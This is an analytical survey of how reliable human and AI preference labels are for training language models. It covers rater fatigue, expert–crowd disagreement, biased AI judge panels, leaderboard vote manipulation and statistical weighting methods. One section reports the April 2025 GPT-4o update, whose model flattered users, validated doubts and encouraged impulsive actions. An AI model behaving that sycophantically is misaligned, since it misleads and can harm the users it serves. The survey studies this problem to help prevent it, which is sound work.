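Poor instructions can have this effect on a whole dataset. The lawyers in the *JudgmentBench* project also scored documents against checklists that legal experts had written for each task. The rankings from those scores barely matched the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.150, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons. Yang and colleagues point out that if a checklist gives points for the wrong things, extra raters will converge on the checklist's ranking rather than the true one. The gap probably overstates how poor the checklists were, because document length helped the lawyers match the intended order in the direct comparisons.

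### Tired and distressed raters

Fatigue makes labels less consistent, but it isn't clear how often it makes raters wrong in the same direction. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

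The timing of the work predicted agreement better than its speed. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and the end of term. Falling agreement is a sign that people are making different mistakes, which more raters can average out. Near-perfect agreement among people working at the same time is harder to interpret, because shared circumstances can produce it as easily as good judgement can.

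Reliability can also change within one sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) picks out a worker from an image-labelling project who was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. (The researchers chose this worker as an extreme case. Average accuracy in the project was 94.9%.)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who work for long periods under strain, or with distressing material, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and are slow to offer practical help. This would push many raters in the same direction. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such a reply by δ, the pooled probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The shift stays the same size however many raters there are,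 even if their errors are otherwise independent.

A reward model that fits the shifted labels exactly scores the sympathetic reply 0.12 higher than it otherwise would. The last stage of training can enlarge this effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the sympathetic reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

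Their framework makes five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- The trained model shows the pattern mostly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical redirection when a user is in distress.
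- On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, they lean towards support over a stock refusal.

General training for warmth should raise warmth about equally on all prompts, and the framework proposes using this to tell the two apart. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

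So far this is a proposal. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than preference ranking. Testing the first prediction requires companies' private records on individual raters. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to find out whether the proposed text measures are reliable and can detect the pattern. Even a positive result would not establish that the raters' state caused the pattern.

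### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had seen the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

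OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. User ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. Other changes in the update included fresher data and adjustments to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

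Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later described the decision to release as the wrong call, and it has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

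The case is a plausible example of a shared error. Many people gave honest ratings that favoured answers agreeing with them, and the number of ratings could not remove that bias. It doesn't show that a smaller crowd would have done better. OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained on fewer ratings, and a tenth as many ratings from the same users would presumably have been just as biased. It is also unknown how much of the change came from the ratings and how much from the rest of the update. The trial that reassured the company involved only a small number of users, so the misleading approval did not depend on a large crowd. The experts' warning was right but vague, so the case is weak evidence that a few experts could have replaced the users.

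### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks one. The site had collected over two million votes by October 2024. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used a public set of 55,000 votes on 64 models to test how much careless voting could change the rankings. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, one of the three models they tracked rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move.

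Random votes favour no particular model, so a larger sample would reduce the disturbance they cause. The three models that Zhao and colleagues examined appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons between them. Deliberate votes for one model, however, all push in the same direction. When Zhao and colleagues assumed that a cheat had cast 10% of the votes for a chosen model, each of the three rose by at least four places. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless or dishonest.

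Careless voters are also hard to identify. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Low agreement therefore doesn't show whether someone is clicking at random or reading carefully but has different tastes. The researchers suggest comparing how each user ranks the models over many votes, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall.

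The site's defences include bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address and checks for malicious users, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Zhao and colleagues still got 100 scripted queries past the bot checks in October 2024, voting only for ties to avoid contaminating the results.

Even honest votes may not settle which models rank highest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing 0.003% of the votes, or 60 in two million, can change the leading positions. Shared tastes are a separate problem that more votes will not solve. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work on crowdsourced preferences in which correcting for answer length substantially reordered the models.

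### Panels of AI judges

A developer can also ask several AI models to judge each pair, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on three sets of 1,000 language questions. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and each had labels from 100 people. On the main set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

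The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On a separate test with preference pairs, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Using models from different companies helped little, since the correlation between judges was 0.39 across companies and about 0.44 within one. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

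Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But the comparison favours people. Kohli treated the human majority's answer as correct, so a mistake that most people made would count as a right answer. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing each vote separately from the 100 labels on a question, which leaves out any habits that particular raters share.

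Newer models perform well on some judging tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When the models rated the sentiment or toxicity of sentences from 1 to 7, their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.11 points. They were also 96.5% accurate at checking answers to hard questions when given the correct solutions. The accuracy figure cannot rule out shared mistakes, because the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed.

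Their toxicity results show a clear shared error. When the scale ran from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than the midpoint. More detailed instructions reduced the error, but adding more judges with the same prompt would not have.

Some biases differ between models, and a mixed panel can dilute those. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that judges from all four model families tested favored answers from their own family. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three of four AI judges had a length bias and the fourth, Skywork, did not. In a majority vote, the other three would still outvote Skywork whenever length decided their votes.

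## How far expert and crowd labels differ in practice

The earlier calculations assumed a gap between an expert and a weaker rater, usually 0.9 against 0.6. To measure the real gap, researchers need experts and crowd workers to judge the same preference pairs, and they need to know which output was better. Several studies meet the first condition but very few meet the second, without which researchers can't tell which group made the mistakes.

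### Two experts and two crowd workers on each pair

The largest comparison of expert and crowd labels comes from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two screened experts and two crowd workers labelled each pair on a five-point scale. The dataset's creators assumed that raters within a group do not vary and left testing this to others. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested it and found that the two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

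Two raters who disagree have no majority, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on about 680 of these pairs (23.6%). The two groups picked opposite winners on about 265 pairs (9.2% of the 2,885). In the remaining 415 or so disagreements, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner.

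The other 7,576 pairs need a rule for splits, and the results depend heavily on the rule chosen. Suppose one expert prefers answer A, the other prefers B, and both crowd workers prefer B. If a split counts as a tie, the groups' labels differ but are not opposite. If a split goes to A, the labels are opposite, and if it goes to B, they agree.

| What happens when a group splits | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
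|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 9.2% and 2.5% figures both refer to the same 265 or so pairs. The first is a share of the 2,885 pairs on which both groups were unanimous, and the second is a share of all 10,461 pairs. The pairs are the same because, when every split vote counts as a tie, the groups can choose opposite winners only if both are unanimous. Most of the 29.8% comes from the rule that split votes go to A. Raters chose B 1.78 times as often as A, so under this rule one group's split vote often becomes an A where the other group chose B. Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound because pairs on which both groups are unanimous are probably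 easier than the rest.

A good part of the 9.2% may be ordinary noise rather than an effect of expertise. Suppose all four raters came from a single pool, and each independently picked the better answer with probability 66%, called a tie with probability 18% and picked the worse answer with probability 16%. Any two of them would disagree on 51% of answer pairs. If one split the four into two groups of two and kept only the answer pairs on which the members of each group agreed with each other, the groups would give different labels 21% of the time and name opposite winners 9% of the time. Those numbers are very close to Jha's, even though this example has no experts. Real answer pairs vary in difficulty, so the close match is partly luck. A better test would compare how often an expert agrees with the other expert and with each crowd worker. MultiPref has the labels for this, but Jha does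 not report the result.

A second dataset, MT-Bench, contains test questions and human votes on different models' answers. Its voters included both the people who built it and experts they recruited, and the two groups overlapped on 292 comparisons. On the 246 where neither group was split, their labels differed 30.5% of the time and they named opposite winners 8.5% of the time (about 21 comparisons). With so few cases, the true rate of opposite winners could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 12%. Still, these two arguably skilled groups named opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

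Jha also found that the disagreement in MultiPref did not come mostly from closely matched models. On a measure that includes the split pairs, the groups' labels differed on 48.1% of pairs in the third where the two models were most alike in overall quality, and on 51.4% in the third where they were furthest apart. The standard rater model predicts fewer mistakes when the quality difference Δ is large. However, Δ measures the difference between two particular answers, and a strong model can easily write a poor answer to one prompt, so this result is only weak evidence against the rater model.

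### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha ranked the six models by how often they won, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd's, and got the same order both times. The ranking of the six models in MT-Bench was also the same with labels from either of its two groups.

A ranking averages thousands of comparisons. When the crowd reverses some of the wins that experts gave a model, it usually reverses some of that model's losses too, and the two largely cancel. In MultiPref, the net shift in each model's win rate was between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Those differences had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the gaps from one model to the next were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimated that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance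 of swapping, though they did not swap. When Jha redrew the pairs at random many times and recomputed both rankings, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the draws.

If more models share the same range of win rates, the gaps between them shrink. With ten evenly spaced models, the gap is 2.2 points, and Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one changes rank. With twenty, the gap is 1.1 points and the chance is 99.97%. These estimates are rougher than they look. Jha supports them by noting that the same method gives 28% for six models, the same as the random redraws, but that calculation assumes the six models are evenly spaced, 4 points apart. With the real gaps, the method gives about 61%, more than twice the figure from the redraws. The general conclusion still holds, since public leaderboards list dozens of models and many are nearly level.

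Reward models learn from labels on individual pairs, and Jha conjectures that they would reproduce the full disagreement between the groups. That may be too pessimistic, because a reward model also combines many labels, so random reversals should partly cancel in training as they do in a ranking. The effect of rater choice on training therefore depends on how much of the 9.2% is systematic, which Jha's figures do not show.

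### AI judges lean towards the crowd

The best sign of a systematic difference comes from Jha's test of AI judges. Three open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, each judged 2,500 MultiPref pairs with the responses in both orders. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. If the four human raters on a pair had been interchangeable, the models should have agreed with both groups equally often.

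| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Changed its choice when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

The agreement figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Jha had planned to use all the pairs for the main measure. On that measure, the lean towards the crowd was smaller, at between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error included zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many pairs had also been inconclusive. The effect is probably real, but it is only a few percentage points.

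Nobody has explained this result. Jha first suspected that noise in the judges' verdicts was hiding a larger lean, but withdrew the idea because the judge whose verdicts changed most often had the largest lean. Another possible explanation is that developers had trained these models on crowd labels, but Jha could not test this without knowing what the training data was. Developers who report how often an AI judge agrees with people should also report who those people were.

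### Trained staff and outside raters

Yan, Lou and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese developer Baichuan, made a smaller comparison of the same kind in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024). Their experts were well-educated staff who had had several rounds of training for the task, and the other group was hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers from one of Baichuan's models, on subjects such as general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. For each pair they could choose either answer or call the two equal.

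Experts and crowd raters agreed on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference in quality where the other saw none, which is a much milder disagreement.

Yan and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a third rater. On a set of 85 cases, it agreed with the experts about 64% of the time and with the outside raters only 44% of the time. According to the appendix, staff had picked these cases with a deliberate focus on pairs where the two human groups disagreed. The 64% therefore cannot be compared with the 70% for human raters, although the main text presents them together as if AI did slightly worse. The results do suggest that GPT-4 tended to agree with the trained staff when the two groups disagreed, whereas Jha found the opposite with other models and other raters.

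In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of sixteen judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more often on law and regulation than on daily life or the arts. So experts can disagree with one another about as often as Baichuan's staff disagreed with the public, where agreement was 70%.

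Experts and crowds can agree much more closely on a narrower question. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert checked 120 TikTok comments that crowd workers had already labelled as hostile to immigrants or not. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all the comments, 96.3% of the 81 on which the crowd had been unanimous, and 71.8% of the 39 on which it had split. If that pattern is typical, disagreement within a crowd is a fair guide to where an expert might overrule it, though three of the expert's fourteen disagreements were with a unanimous crowd.

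### People who disagree with themselves

Some of the disagreement between groups arises because individuals don't always repeat their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and only one answer in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

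This sample is very small. The 75 judgements came from only ten people, and even if they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals, because participants could also move to "about the same" on the second occasion. But the figure gives an idea of how much disagreement to expect from noise. Someone who reports a settled preference correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will repeat a choice 68% of the time. Two such people with the same preferences will agree just as often. Experts and outsiders could therefore agree only 70% of the time even if both groups had the same preferences.

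Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, collected more examples of people contradicting themselves. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so the cases do not show how common such changes are.

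In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in this dataset that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. For the pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the figure was 24.2%.

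### What happened when researchers removed inconsistent raters

A developer might drop any raters who are less consistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's appendix does not support this figure, though others have repeated it.

The paper documents inconsistency in two datasets, but the 18.6% figure applies only to PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency score and split the raters at the median into two halves of about 50 people. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting a rating above 50 as a yes. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent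 half changed it on 11.

Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. Adding the other 11 gives 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine two separate tests, one of which excluded the consistent raters. The abstract also says that filtering moves the average rating by more than 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

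Even 11.3% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts, where a small shift in the average is enough to change the majority. Removing 50 raters at random would also have changed some verdicts, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many.

The larger problem is that the inconsistency score does not measure whether people change their answers. Language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. A rater's score for a theme is the variance of their ratings within it, divided by the variance expected from an equally large random selection of their own ratings. A low score means the person gave similar ratings to everything in the theme.

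Prompts on the same theme can differ a great deal in how harmful they are. One prompt in PluriHarms asks how a school records its pupils' grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps on them. Ghafouri and colleagues say that people should rate the second as more harmful, and on average people did, at 51 against 28. But a rater who distinguishes sharply between the two has more variance in their privacy ratings, and so looks less consistent than someone who rates every privacy prompt at 60.

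This could also explain why the raters with low scores judged prompts to be more harmful on average (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that unstable raters are too permissive. The same pattern would appear if some people reacted strongly to any mention of a sensitive topic while others read the request more closely. In that case, the filter would have removed some of the better raters. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

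### Who counts as an expert

The studies so far use "expert" for quite different people. MultiPref's experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, and Baichuan's were trained employees. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), the experts were the researchers themselves, who carefully labelled 300 answers. A finding about one of these groups may not apply to another.

Asking people whether they are experts can be a nearly useless way to find accurate raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a task in which people had to work out how many people the word "they" referred to. Native English speakers on the crowdwork site Prolific who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students with a background in the subject scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The researchers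 suspect that Prolific's wording did not make clear that they wanted people who had studied linguistics.

Agreement among experts also doesn't settle whose labels are right. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives examples of conversations that crowd workers read differently from experts. In these examples, no two experts disagreed about whether a reply dismissed or validated someone's feelings. Their training presumably gave them a common standard, but that standard may not be the right one.

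### Tests with a known answer

To find out whether experts or crowd raters are right, researchers need a correct label that doesn't come from either group's votes. They can add errors to correct answers, or use problems whose solutions a program can check. Both groups then have to judge the same pairs under the same instructions, without knowing where the errors are.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared crowd and expert judgements of the same answers. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, and others contained factual or language errors. Half of the versions were about 50 words long and the rest about 100. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited any that did not match the intended version. On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers with long records of accepted work made about 5,280 comparisons. The experts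 were twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and they judged 200 of the same comparisons.

Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected score of one side against the other. A tie counts as half a win. Their ratings imply these results:

| The better answer and its rival | Crowd | Experts |
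|---|---|---|
| Correct, against one minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Correct, against several minor errors | 58% | 69% |
| Correct, against several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short and correct, against long with major errors | 42% | 69% |

Neither group took much notice of a single minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number. The experts penalised major errors far more heavily than the crowd did. If we treat the crowd's 59% as an accuracy and assume independent errors, a majority vote would need about two dozen crowd workers to match one expert on that row. On the last row, no number of crowd workers would be enough, because they favoured the long, wrong answer more than half the time.

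In a second round, Wu and Aji asked people to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The crowd still gave short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy rating as short correct ones (955 against 963), so caring more about length than about truth was not its only problem.

This is evidence that the better-educated group was more often right, but some versions of the answers appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons, so the experts' percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. The questions also needed no special knowledge, and some of the planted errors were absurd, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The experts may have done better because they read more carefully, and a developer could perhaps get careful reading more cheaply by screening crowd raters.

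*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* adds some support using errors that the researchers did not plant. Ordinary raters noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did in their own careful labelling, and they missed more when an answer sounded assertive. The researchers' labels are also judgements, though they are independent of the crowd's.

Real specialists can also do badly on harder material. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known correct verdicts among the rest, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Since 120 of the 143 contained a planted error, rejecting all of them would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many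 false claims.

The same specialists then reviewed verdicts from a series of increasingly capable AI systems, with the evidence for each verdict. After three rounds, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again, but most of the corrections followed a correct verdict from the AI. This suggests that experts also need time and evidence to judge a hard pair well. Huang and colleagues did not test crowd workers, so their results cannot show how much the specialists' knowledge helped.

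## Giving reliable raters more weight

A developer with labels from an expert and several weaker raters can count every vote but give the more accurate raters more weight. A short formula gives the best weights when the raters' accuracy is known. Developers seldom know it, so most of the research is about estimating accuracy from the votes alone.

### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose an expert who is right with probability 0.9 prefers answer A, and two raters who are each right with probability 0.6 prefer answer B. All three judge independently, and before they vote, A and B are equally likely to be better. If A is better, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The votes are four times as likely if A is better, so A is better with probability 0.8, even though the majority prefers B.

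The same calculation works for any panel. Each rater multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by p/(1 − p). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each vote the weight

weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The proof is short: for every possible pattern of votes, the rule picks the answer more likely to be right, so any other rule must sometimes pick the less likely one. The weight is the same log-odds score as in Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's test for newcomers, so here too a team needs to know only its raters' βs and not how hard each pair is.

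The expert's weight is 2.20 and each weaker rater's is 0.41. Six weaker raters who all disagree with the expert therefore outvote the expert, with a total weight of 2.43, but five do not, with a total of 2.03. The expert is right 54% of the time when five weaker raters all disagree and 44% of the time when six do.

| Raters in all (one expert, the rest at p = 0.6) | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
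|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| 7 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
| 11 | 0.814 | 0.906 |
| 21 | 0.861 | 0.923 |
| 41 | 0.920 | 0.952 |

Equal votes make no use of the expert's extra skill. Following the expert alone ignores what the other raters know, which loses very little in small panels, because the weaker raters have almost nothing to add, but about five points in the panel of 41.

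With the right weights, an extra rater never makes the panel less accurate. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. Berend and Kontorovich show that the error rate falls roughly exponentially with the sum of (p − 1/2) × ln(p/(1 − p)) over all raters, and no term in that sum is negative. The expert contributes 0.88 and each weaker rater 0.04, so by this measure one expert counts as much as about 22 weaker raters.

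The weights do not have to be exact. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) gives an example of five raters with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Equal votes give an accuracy of 0.82. The best weights give 0.90, because the strongest rater outweighs the other four combined. The weights could instead come from a judge who is right only 60% of the time and grades each rater by how often they agree. The judge agrees with the strongest rater 58% of the time and with each of the weakest 52% of the time. All five weights shrink, and the other four raters can now overrule the strongest if they all agree, but accuracy is still 0.898.

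That figure assumes the judge has measured the agreement rates exactly. It takes about 550 pairs per rater to tell 58% from 52% with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors). With a perfect answer key, the same two raters would score about 90% and 60%, and 15 pairs per rater would be enough.

### When a simple majority is already the best rule

If all raters are equally accurate and each answer is right half the time, the best weights are equal and the weighted vote is a simple majority. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) studied the case where one answer is right more often than the other. They assume that all raters have the same error rate, below 50%, whichever answer is right. A simple majority is then the best possible rule on every item exactly when the share of items for which each answer is right lies between the error rate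 and one minus the error rate.

The condition compares the evidence in a vote with the evidence in the shares. If B is the correct answer for 80% of items, the shares favour B with a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A vote from a rater who errs 30% of the time has a weight of 0.85, so a one-vote majority for A is not enough to outweigh the shares. In a simulation with three such raters, the majority was right 78.6% of the time, against 84.1% for a rule that took the shares into account. If the shares are between 30% and 70%, they count for less than one vote and can't overturn a majority.

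Preference pairs easily meet this condition. If a developer shuffles the order of the two answers, each position holds the better one half the time, and any error rate below 50% qualifies.

The theorem is little help when reliability varies widely, because it assumes that all raters are equally reliable. For the expert and two raters at 0.6, the answers are balanced, yet majority vote is still 11 points worse than the best rule. When answers are balanced, the log-odds weights show whether a simple majority is best. In a panel of three, it is best if no rater outweighs the other two combined. In a panel of five, the three weakest raters must together outweigh the two strongest. Raters at 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80 meet this condition (combined weights of 2.89 against 2.65), while Abramowitz and Mattei's five fall far short (1.22 against 3.04).

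Purificato and colleagues extend their result to some unequal panels, including those with small random differences between raters. For three raters who average 70% on balanced items, this extension guarantees the result only if each rater is within about two percentage points of that average.

Their other extension covers two groups whose errors mirror each other. In one simulation, three raters were right 58% of the time when the first answer was correct and 80% when the second was, and for four others these rates were reversed. When one answer was correct in 55% of cases and the other in 45%, majority vote and the best rule were both right 86.9% of the time. When the split was 95% to 5%, majority vote was right 84.4% of the time and the best rule 96.4%. The theorem requires both groups to be equally informative overall, so it does not cover one expert among weak raters.

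The same paper's results on real labels show that weighting workers individually can improve accuracy. On a set of crowd labels for the sentiment of film reviews, majority vote was right 88.7% of the time. A rule that used the true average error rates but treated every worker alike was right 89.1% of the time. The best method that estimated each worker's reliability separately reached 91.7%.

### Estimating reliability from the votes

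Without an answer key, a team can still learn something from who agrees with whom. Two raters who are both usually right will agree often, while a rater who guesses will agree with everyone about half the time. In 1979 Dawid and Skene turned this idea into a procedure that researchers still use:

1. Guess the right answer on each item by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label when each answer was right.
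3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is on each item, so that better raters count for more.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose the expert and the two raters at 0.6 have all judged the same very large set of pairs. The expert agrees with the majority on 82% of them, and each of the others does so on 76%, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. These are too high for the weaker raters, whose own votes helped to make the majority. When those two both disagree with the expert, the estimates imply only a 31% chance that the expert is right, although the true figure is 80%. The second round lowers the estimates to 0.78 for the expert and 0.70 for the others. After six rounds, the procedure begins to favour the expert's answer on these pairs, and further rounds move the estimates slowly towards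 0.9 and 0.6.

The procedure doesn't always recover like this. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) explain in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that every round makes the estimates fit the votes better, but the rounds can end at a solution that is better than similar ones and not necessarily the best overall. This is more likely when the first guess is poor, as majority vote can be.

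*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to preference pairs. Raters can prefer either answer or call a tie, so each rater gets a three-by-three table of rates. The table distinguishes a rater who often picks the wrong answer from one who avoids choosing. The method drops pairs whose most likely label is a tie and gives the most weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

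They report better results than standard training, although their weights for this last step favour reliable raters much less strongly than log odds would. A rater's weight is their average accuracy over the three labels, so a rater who picks labels at random still gets more than a third of the weight of one whose average accuracy is 0.9. A pair on which the raters are evenly split also keeps at least half the training weight of a unanimous one.

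### The spectral method

Parisi and colleagues found a way to calculate reliability without the repeated rounds. Count a vote for the first answer as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. If errors are independent and each answer is right half the time, the covariance of two raters' votes is how often they agree minus how often they disagree, and it equals

(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

In the running example, three agreement rates are enough to calculate the expert's accuracy, p, without any known answers. The two weaker raters agree with each other on 52% of pairs, which gives a covariance of 0.04. Each agrees with the expert on 58%, which gives a covariance of 0.16. Multiplying the expert's two covariances and dividing by the third gives 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64. This is the square of 2p − 1, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 0.9.

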